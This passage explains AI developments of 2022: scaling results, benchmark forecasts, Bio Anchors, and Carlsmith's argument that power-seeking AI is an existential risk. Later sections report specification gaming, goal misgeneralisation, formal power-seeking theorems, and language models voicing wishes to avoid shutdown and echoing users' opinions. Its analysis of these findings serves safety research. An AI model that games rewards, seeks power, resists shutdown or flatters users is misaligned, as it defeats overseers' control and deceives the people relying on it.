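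Minerva also relied on step-by-step prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had described that January in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They added working to the sample answers in a few-shot prompt, and the model then wrote out its own working before answering the next question. In one sample, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer explains that 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, the method raised PaLM's score from about 18 percent to 57 percent without changing the model's weights. Models much smaller than 100 billion parameters gained nothing, because they wrote fluent working that was wrong.

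A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that answers immediately has to do the whole calculation within that limit. Writing out the steps gives it more computation and lets it use its earlier results. In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that they could do without the worked samples. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised the score of one of OpenAI's models on GSM8K from 10 percent to 41 percent. The model already had the ability, but earlier tests hadn't revealed it. A low score can therefore mean that the testers haven't found the right prompt, which supports Bowman's warning about confident claims of what models can't do.

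One of the MATH problems is to find where a line crosses the y-axis, given that it is parallel to y = 4x + 6 and passes through the point (5, 10). A version of Minerva wrote that the slope must be 4, set up y − 10 = 4(x − 5), simplified this to y = 4x − 10 and answered −10. It used a different method from the solution supplied with the benchmark.

The researchers had the largest model write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. Wrong solutions can end in many different answers, so the correct answer can be the most common even when the model reaches it only a third of the time.

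| Model | MATH score, one attempt (%) | MATH score, majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8 | not reported |
| Minerva, 8 billion | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| Minerva, 62 billion | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| Minerva, 540 billion | 33.6 | 50.3 |

These scores only partly support Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis. PaLM was three times the size of GPT-3 but barely beat the 2021 record, and the smallest Minerva outscored PaLM with a sixtieth of the parameters. Most of the gain came from the mathematical text and the voting, though larger Minervas beat smaller ones. The result counted more against Marcus's view that reasoning would need tools besides deep learning, because Minerva had no calculator and no built-in rules of algebra.

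A model could also have got half marks by remembering solutions that were on the web. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched their mathematical web pages for the 100 problems that the middle-sized model had answered correctly with the most confidence, and found none of them. They also rewrote twenty problems that the model had solved, changing the wording or the numbers, and it did about as well on the new versions. Twenty is a small sample, and the search did not cover the papers or PaLM's original training text. Still, a model that had only memorised answers should have failed when the numbers changed.

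The marking was a little generous because it checked only final answers. When the researchers read the working behind the middle-sized model's correct answers, they estimated that 8 percent rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30 percent for the hardest problems. The largest Minerva added ten-digit numbers correctly more than 80 percent of the time, well beyond the "three plus five" that Bender and Koller had thought too hard for a pure language model. With eighteen digits, its accuracy fell to just over 20 percent. Someone who has learned to carry digits can add numbers of either length, given patience, so the model had learned something more general than a table of sums but less general than the method taught in school.

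### Scoring the forecasters

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent intervals. Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found that somewhat worrying, since it suggested that abilities were improving quickly while safety was improving slowly. The robustness result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it came from a single benchmark of small photographs and was within the range the forecasters had allowed for.

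The forecasters missed by so much on MATH partly because of luck. If Google had published Minerva a day later, the best published score on 30 June would still have been about 7 percent, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But Minerva had also nearly reached their figure for 2025, so a later date would only have delayed the evidence that they had underestimated progress.

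The forecasters may not have been trying very hard. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes, spread over four years and 60 to 70 people. The platform also limited how wide some of their distributions could be. Steinhardt could check their forecasts against those of Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. He had paid the group about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, with no limits on its distributions. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

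Steinhardt registered his own predictions in July 2022 and scored all the forecasters again a year later. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. Steinhardt reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that he had slightly overestimated the MATH score and underestimated the MMLU score, and that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had done marginally better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters came last. The MMLU result was again far outside their range, even though they had submitted their forecasts a month after he published his.

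Steinhardt also assessed forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues had AI experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong records) make predictions and try, mostly without success, to persuade each other. The tournament asked about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt could not score it directly and used Metaculus's newer forecasts as a stand-in for the actual results. Those gave a 50 percent chance that the 2024 result on MMLU would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30 percent chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH the chances were 25 and 15 percent. In the tournament's opening round, the superforecasters had put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55 percent, because they had failed to anticipate Minerva. The experts did better, but some may have seen the Minerva paper before the deadline.

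This changed Steinhardt's mind about experts. In 2022 he had thought that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd, but he based this on hallway conversations and his own surprise. When experts wrote down numbers with a little money at stake, they did fairly well. The contest is therefore good evidence that a paid crowd underestimated progress on two tests, but weaker evidence about the field. Open Philanthropy (2023) also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated progress.

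Results on MATH continued to exceed the forecasts. Barnett (2021) posted the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* on Metaculus, and it closed in January 2025 at 94.8 percent. In 2021, Hypermind forecasters had expected 52 percent by June 2025. Harder contests have since replaced MATH, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems achieved perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

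### Chinchilla

Chinchilla, a DeepMind model smaller than its rivals, held the MMLU record in June 2022. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had built it to test their correction to the scaling laws, which they set out that March in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Kaplan and colleagues had advised laboratories to spend most of any extra computation on bigger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the biggest models had been trained on far too little text.

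Training a language model takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when back-propagation computes changes to the weights. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and later trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

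Gopher: 6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.0 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations

Chinchilla: 6 × (7.0 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

By this rough formula, Chinchilla used about 17 percent more computation in training than Gopher, which is close enough for a comparison. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but beat it on a wide range of tests, leading by more than 7 points on MMLU according to *EfficientLLM* (2025). Because it had fewer parameters, it also needed less computation to produce each token.

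Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted their law to more than 400 models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the best model size N grows roughly as C^0.45 and the best amount of training text D as C^0.55. A laboratory with ten times the computation should therefore make its model about 2.8 times as large and train it on about 3.5 times as much text. At Chinchilla's scale, this means about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than 2. This ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation but doesn't account for the computation needed to run the model afterwards, so developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for much longer.

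This could encourage people who expected rapid progress, because laboratories had been wasting computation and could improve their models without buying more. Doubters could point out that the supply of text had become a constraint. A model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would need 3.5 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio, more than ten times what OpenAI had used. The scaling law of 2020 was a poor guide to what laboratories should do, even though it accurately described what they had tried.

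### PaLM and the question of emergence

Google released PaLM days after Chinchilla came out, too late to apply its findings. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, about 1.4 per parameter, and by the same formula its training took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Gopher's. Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues reported in *PaLM* (2022) that the model beat the average human score on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by many researchers, though the best humans still did better. Readers were more struck by a page on which PaLM gave sensible explanations of why jokes were funny. The researchers had written the jokes themselves so that the model could not have seen them before.

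On some BIG-bench tasks, scores changed little between the smaller versions of PaLM and then rose steeply in the largest. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (June 2022), Wei and colleagues collected such cases from several families of models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. On three-digit addition, for example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply from that size on.

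If that is how abilities arrive, it matters for safety as well as for forecasting. LeCun had argued in 2019 that engineers could add safeguards when bad behaviour appeared. His plan works better if a dangerous ability first appears in a weak form.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. If a test gives credit only when the whole answer is right, the expected score is p⁵.

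| Accuracy on each digit, p (%) | Whole answer correct, p⁵ (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3 |
| 70 | 17 |
| 90 | 59 |
| 98 | 90 |

The left-hand column rises steadily, while the right-hand column starts near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gave partial credit, and the sudden improvement became gradual. They found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough measure.

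Their argument explains the shape of many curves and gives forecasters some hope, because a smoother measure may reveal progress that the usual score hides. The abilities are still real, and the argument does not rule out real jumps in some tasks. Someone who needs a sum done has little use for four correct digits out of five, and someone worried about a model that can break into computers cares whether the whole attack works. But a flat line on a benchmark in 2021 was weaker evidence of inability than it looked, and MATH also marked answers as all or nothing.

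### Gato

All these models only produced text, but in May 2022 DeepMind announced one, Gato, that also took actions. *A Generalist Agent*, by Scott Reed and colleagues, describes how they trained it on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. They converted all the data into tokens, so that words, image patches and arm movements became items in one sequence. Gato learned to predict the next item in recordings of expert performance. To play a game, it predicted which button the expert would have pressed, and the computer pressed it. Gato used a single set of weights for all the tasks and reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of them.

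Nando de Freitas, one of the researchers, then wrote on Twitter that "the game is over" and that the rest was a matter of scale. His list of remaining work included larger models, better memory, more kinds of data and greater efficiency. The paper gives his claim little support. Gato had only 1.2 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-2, and its performance improved with size, but it was mostly imitating specialist programs that other researchers had already trained. A system trained on 600 tasks should learn a new one faster, but Gato's earlier training helped with only some new tasks, and it didn't help with boxing, an Atari game Gato hadn't been trained on.

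Gato weakened the idea that acting in the world would need a fundamentally different kind of machine from writing about it. It did not show that a machine that could do both would have goals it would defend. Gato had learned to imitate experts' actions, such as button presses, and nothing in its training rewarded it for staying switched on.

### Two alternatives to scaling

Gary Marcus had published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus that March, a month before PaLM. He began with Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and pointed out that radiologists still had their jobs. He argued that deep learning was good when rough results were enough and stakes were low, but could not be trusted with unusual cases. He called the scaling laws observations that might stop holding, and objected that they described how well a model predicts the next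 word rather than the comprehension people want from it. Larger models had become more fluent without becoming reliably more truthful. He proposed combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which manipulate explicit rules and variables. In a recent competition to play NetHack, a complex dungeon game, the best symbolic entry had beaten the best neural one by about three to one.

People who thought Marcus was wrong could soon cite PaLM, Minerva and Gato as evidence. Minerva is the strongest evidence against his article, because competition mathematics requires the sort of abstract reasoning that he did not expect scaling to produce, and the benchmark does not reward a good guess at the next word. His complaint about reliability held up much better. Minerva still failed half the problems, and some of the errors that Lewkowycz and colleagues examined in the smallest version involved invented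 facts and mathematical objects. The disagreement was partly about what counts as a wall. Marcus meant the lack of dependable understanding, so a record score did not settle the matter, but a critic who defines the wall that way needs to say what error rate would show that a model had got past it.

LeCun also rejected the view that scale was enough, but he wanted to keep deep learning. In June 2022 he circulated *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a proposal for a system that would learn how the world works mainly by watching it, as he thinks babies do. Its central part is a world model, a network that takes the present state s and a possible action a and predicts the next state:

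s(t+1) = model(s(t), a(t))

To choose what to do, the system proposes a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict the resulting states, and adds up the penalties for those states. It adjusts the actions to lower the total, carries out the first one, and plans again. LeCun argued that trying to predict every pixel of a video is hopeless, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. He wanted the network to predict an abstract summary of the next scene that left out such details. He thought language models lacked both this knowledge of the physical world and the ability to plan.

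The paper proposed a design but reported no working system, so in 2022 it had no results to compare with Minerva's. LeCun and Zador had written in 2019 that machines would have no drives unless people gave them some, and the paper described how to do that. The machine would act to keep a cost low, and part of that cost would be built in and unchangeable, playing the role that pain and hunger play in animals. LeCun expected such systems to have something like emotions. The design is consistent with the 2019 essay, because engineers would choose the drives. But the machine would plan ahead to meet a fixed objective, as Russell's coffee robot did, and its safety would depend on the engineers having written the right one. Agreeing with LeCun about language models was therefore no reason to conclude that AI would remain a passive tool.

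### Ajeya Cotra changes her forecast

Ajeya Cotra was one of the few people in this dispute who had written down when they expected very capable AI, and why, in enough detail for anyone to trace a change of mind. She was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on extreme risks from AI, and in 2020 she drafted a long report known as "Bio Anchors". Filan (2021) interviewed her about it in *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

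She set out to forecast transformative AI, which she defined as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, and then when somebody could afford it.

The brain supplied the starting point. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that it does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, on the assumption that each synapse fires about once a second and that each firing is worth between one and ten operations. Human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, so Cotra allowed for a model ten times as demanding, at 10¹⁶. Training it would then cost roughly

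C = F × H × D

where F is the operations the model does per second, D is the number of data points it needs, and H is the "horizon length", the number of seconds it must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. For a language model H is about a second, since the next word arrives at once. For a game of StarCraft it might be ten minutes. With Cotra's median estimate of 22 trillion data points, a horizon of one second gives about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, and a horizon of an hour gives 8 × 10³². GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10²³.

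Nobody knew which horizon was right, so she used three ranges, with centres from roughly 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. She also added three other anchors. The smallest was the computation a brain does while a child grows up, about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for about a billion seconds). The largest was all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems since the first neurons. The third was based on the amount of information in the human genome. The full range covered about 22 orders of magnitude. She weighted the anchors by judgement, giving little weight to the childhood one because models had always needed far more data than people to learn a task. She told Filan that this weighting was the most subjective part, though equal weights would have given a similar median.

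She then projected how quickly computation would get cheaper, spending would grow and algorithms would improve. This gave a median date of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in August 2022.

| Transformative AI by | Cotra's probability in 2020 (%) | Cotra's probability in August 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | not stated | 15 |
| 2036 | 15 | 35 |
| 2040 | not stated | 50 |
| 2050 | 50 | 60 |

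She calculated that her odds of transformative AI by 2036 had roughly tripled, from 0.15/0.85 to 0.35/0.65. This meant that what she had seen and thought about since 2020 must have been about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

Most of that change came from rethinking her assumptions. Most importantly, she decided she had set the bar too high by imagining a system able to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting systems could speed up the rest. If human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI assistance that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year. Programming also gives quick feedback and comes with a huge supply of examples, so a shorter training horizon seemed plausible. She no longer thought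 that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which might take very long horizons to train. She therefore gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up something like GPT-3 to the size of a brain would be enough.

Another reason was that useful products would attract money, which would pay for more research and make progress faster than the old trends implied. She also found that she had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

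The new results came lower on Cotra's list. Deep learning had not stalled between 2020 and 2022, as it could have, and this made her modestly more confident in a premise she had already given an 80 percent probability. Progress on benchmarks had also beaten the forecasts, which she took as some reason to expect AI sooner, though she was unsure how much weight to give it. Steinhardt's contest was therefore a real but minor influence on the best-documented change of mind of that year. Cotra said that the changes were gradual and that no sharp shift had prompted her to write.

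Some evidence pointed to a later date. She was surprised that companies had done so little with language models commercially. Chinchilla also made her forecast later, because her method based the model's size on the brain's, and Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a model of a given size needs more data than previously thought. Several readers objected that a discovery that makes training more efficient should not be a reason to expect AI later. They were right about the practical effect, and their objection showed how much her forecast depended on the assumption that a transformative model must be about as large as a brain.

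Readers also noticed that her numbers implied a chance of transformative AI of nearly 4 percent a year until 2040 and only 1 percent a year in the following decade. She answered that spending on training could not keep growing so fast for so long, so if transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, it would become less likely to arrive in any given year. She also acknowledged social pressure. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, though she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have called them too early.

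In 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed her method in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thought she had been right about what her critics found strangest. Progress had come mainly from more computation, it had been fairly smooth, and companies had increased their spending about as fast as she predicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had objected that some new approach would make all such calculations useless, but no such approach had yet appeared.

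Cotra badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. The main study she used found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built in 2012, had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68 percent a year. Cotra suspected that progress on a transformative model would be slower and reduced this to about 30 percent. The research group Epoch later measured a rate of about 200 percent for leading models. Researchers had few improvements left to find for matching AlexNet, which was by then an easy problem, but many for frontier models. She had warned in the report that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

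Combined with the growth in computation, the error meant that effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while her model had it growing by a factor of about 3.6. Alexander says it had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one input was wrong, since 2030 matches what many informed people now expect. But their expectations are also forecasts, and they have watched the same growth in computation that now goes into the model, so their agreement with it is weaker confirmation than it looks.

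## Why a capable system might be dangerous, and whether it would be alive

Cotra forecast when very capable AI might arrive, and her forecast could be right even if that AI turned out to be harmless. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, her colleague Carlsmith (2021) set out the case for expecting harm. He wrote the argument as six premises and gave each a probability, so that anyone who disagreed could say where. The harm he considered was existential catastrophe, roughly an event that destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future.

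### The wrong goal

Carlsmith's argument is about a system that is good at doing something its designers did not want, not one that breaks down. He compares it to a heat-seeking missile that chases the wrong target.

A system can come to behave like this when its designers reward the wrong thing. They often cannot measure what they want, so they reward something that usually goes with it. OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The program scored best by driving in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly, so it never finished the race, and it kept crashing and catching fire.

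Researchers call this specification gaming. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, Hadshar (2023) found strong evidence for it, mostly from games and simulations but also from products in use. One system deployed in health care in 2019 used patients' predicted costs to estimate how ill they were. Because Black patients had unequal access to care, less was spent on them, and the system rated them as healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. None of the cases she found was catastrophic, but she cites an experiment in which more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal than less capable ones, sometimes very suddenly.

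One objection Yampolskiy collected was that a very clever system would surely understand what people meant. Carlsmith expects it would, but doesn't think this solves the problem. If developers trained a sophisticated agent to get bananas in a world full of people, it might learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever people gave it bananas for doing so, but its goal would still be to get bananas.

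A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its designers have rewarded the right one. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people came to care about things that used to go along with passing on genes, such as sex, status and avoiding injury. They now use contraception to have sex without having children. Carlsmith's example for machines is a program trained to leave mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. The program might learn to look for exits or for green arrows, and nobody could tell which until someone moved the arrow.

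### Why a machine would seek power

Most wrong goals would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it serves. People might be hurt, but engineers could fix the problem. The system would be much more dangerous if it also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or stopped the engineers from taking it offline.

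Carlsmith expects a system that plans ahead and understands the world to tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. This generalises Russell's point that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Besides staying switched on, a system could benefit from keeping its goals unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. OpenAI had seen a very simple version of this when it trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek. It rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but they learned to seize the blocks and ramps in the room and lock them in place. A system can therefore learn to take control of useful objects without being directly rewarded for it. Nobody had tried to discourage this behaviour, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training could prevent it.

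Carlsmith answers two common objections. The first is that people are intelligent, yet most do not seem hungry for power. He replies that this is partly because power is hard to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. The second is LeCun and Zador's point about evolution, which he answers much as Russell does, by arguing that power is useful to a machine whatever its history.

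He takes a stronger version of their objection more seriously. Evolution did not select against the love of power in humans, but developers could train a system not to seek it. He thinks this might work, though the system would have to keep rejecting plans it could recognise as useful. He also says this part of the argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

### Carlsmith's estimate

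The argument applies to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would achieve. In the table, each probability assumes all the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability (%) | Running product (%) |
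|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65 | 65 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 | 52 |
| It is much harder to build ones that will not seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40 | 21 |
| Some of those in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 14 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 | 5.4 |
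| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 5.1 |

Carlsmith's estimate was therefore about 5 percent. Much of the doubt comes from the third premise. He expected a system that is safe in every possible situation to be very hard to build, but a developer only needs one that is safe in the situations it will meet, and he could not tell how hard that would be. The fifth premise matters as much, because a world that had suffered a trillion dollars of damage, roughly equal to six Hurricane Katrinas, would have strong reasons to act before things got worse.

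The table also shows which premises were at issue in the disputes of the 2010s. Marcus doubted the first premise, at least for deep learning alone. LeCun's confidence in safeguards relates to the third and fourth. Moravec, who welcomed machines as humanity's heirs, would have rejected the sixth. Researchers who heard similar arguments in interviews in early 2022 could also accept some premises and reject others.

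The final number is very uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the result ran from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. The method may also bias the answer downwards, because people hesitate to call any claim nearly certain, and so an argument with more steps tends to produce a smaller number. He restated the argument in three steps and again got about 5 percent, but he had deliberately kept his figures consistent, so this was not an independent check. Social pressure may have biased his answer upwards, since he noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. Cotra described the same pressure in her own circle.

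In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. He gave only the new total, so it is unclear which premises he had come to think more likely. Raising just one of the 40s in the table to 80 would double the earlier estimate.

### The power-seeking theorem

Carlsmith's claim that power is useful for almost any goal rests on intuition and examples. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) proved a version of it. The paper was partly a response to LeCun and Zador's suspicion that people who feared power-seeking machines were projecting human instincts onto them.

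The setting is a simplified world with a finite number of states. An agent moves from state to state by choosing actions, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

An even smaller example shows the same idea. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches state A and stays there forever. If it goes right, it can choose B or C and stay there forever. Suppose the three states are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, in some order, and the agent's goal is to maximize its average reward over the long run. A is worth the most in two of the six possible assignments of points, and B or C is worth the most in the other four. Going right is therefore optimal for two thirds of the reward functions, although none of them explicitly rewards having options or power. If A means "switched off" and the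 agent could reach 999 other final states by staying on, being switched off is best in only one in a thousand assignments.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward an agent can expect to obtain from it, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being there, which the agent cannot influence. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay there can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

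"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proved that when one choice offers everything another does and more, in a sense the paper defines formally, it is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the other. In Pac-Man, for example, moving into a ghost ends the game, and avoiding the ghost is optimal under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

The theorem is a good answer to the charge that power-seeking has to come from a human-like instinct, but a weaker answer to LeCun's confidence in engineers. It counts every arrangement of rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards with care and could choose ones that make switching off optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, though they thought good rewards might be hard to specify. They also acknowledged that their results covered only optimal policies, while trained systems in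 complicated environments are rarely optimal. Having many options is also different from having power over people, and they did not yet understand formally when an agent that sought options would take power away from others.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the result beyond optimal policies to many decision procedures that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting. But the prediction for trained machines remained conditional. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that learned policies should tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. Experimenters were finding that learned policies sometimes optimise something else.

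### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and rewarded them only for reaching it. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

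The networks that Marcus trained on even numbers had made a similar mistake, because nothing in their training distinguished the intended rule from a simpler one. Those networks gave wrong answers, whereas the CoinRun agent kept its skill and used it to pursue a different goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A skilful agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than a clumsy one, because it can steer itself into situations that are much worse than doing nothing.

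In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent tended to gather every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had learned to pursue a resource for its own sake, even though keys had only ever been useful for opening chests.

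In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a training method that led an agent to the coin without any reward in the new levels. But everyone knew which confusion to look for in CoinRun. Developers of a more general system would have to guess which features of its training had always happened to occur together.

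In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found the problem in more advanced systems. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order. The agent still followed the bot and kept losing points, although it could see its score falling and would have scored higher by standing still.

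They also gave DeepMind's Gopher a prompt containing ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then works out a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. The examples had all included a question, and Gopher behaved as though asking one were part of the task. The mistake did not require a change to the model's weights, because the examples were in the prompt.

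Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour, so a system can have a goal in their sense without representing it internally or desiring anything. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. The results favoured "move right", but this is only the simplest description of what the agent did. Hadshar notes that researchers could not look inside a system to find out what goal, if any, it had learned. She also found no example that had caused harm outside a demonstration.

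The experiments support one premise of the argument for danger, that a system trained with correct rewards may still learn the wrong goal. They do not show that such a system will plan for the long term or resist correction.

### What models wrote about being switched off

In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues reported a result that seemed to bear more directly on resistance. They tested language models of different sizes on questions about their preferences. According to Hadshar, larger models were more likely to express a wish to gain power and avoid shutdown. The same was true of models with more training on human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Both groups were also more likely to agree with whatever opinion the user expressed.

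This was troubling because companies made their products more useful mainly by building bigger models and training them with human feedback. It also fits Branwen's suggestion that a model could learn from human writing to imitate human drives.

But Hadshar notes that expressing a willingness to seek power is different from seeking it. People write a lot about wanting to survive, and about fictional machines that want to, so a model that imitates human writing better might say such things more often without acting on them. The results don't show what a model would do if it could prevent its own shutdown. Even a model that is only continuing a story about a machine resisting its makers might do harm if its output controlled other software.

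In 2023 Hadshar judged the whole argument "concerning but inconclusive". She knew of no public case of misaligned power-seeking in the real world, though incidents with AI agents since 2024 have changed the record. She thought the conceptual case was much stronger than the experimental one. Several of the researchers she interviewed said that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern. She interviewed only six, all working on existential risk from AI, so their agreement is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that the experiments of 2021 and 2022 mostly illustrated what worried people already believed. Researchers who distrusted abstract arguments had less reason to be persuaded.

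### LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, said that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. His main evidence was what LaMDA had written about itself. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes part of the conversation in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023). Lemoine wrote that he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. "Absolutely," it replied. "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." It added that it was aware of its existence and felt happy or sad at times.

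A Google spokesperson told the *Washington Post* that the company's team had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and told him there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient "and lots of evidence against it".

Lemoine had asked LaMDA a leading question. Reed Berkowitz put the same question to GPT-3 with one word changed, asking if it would like people to know that it was *not* sentient. Its answers on different attempts included "That's correct", "I don't really want to be sentient" and "Well, I am sentient". Berkowitz tested a different model, so this does not prove that LaMDA would have changed its answer. But Chalmers thought reports that changed so easily were poor evidence of consciousness, especially from a system trained on a huge amount of human writing about it.

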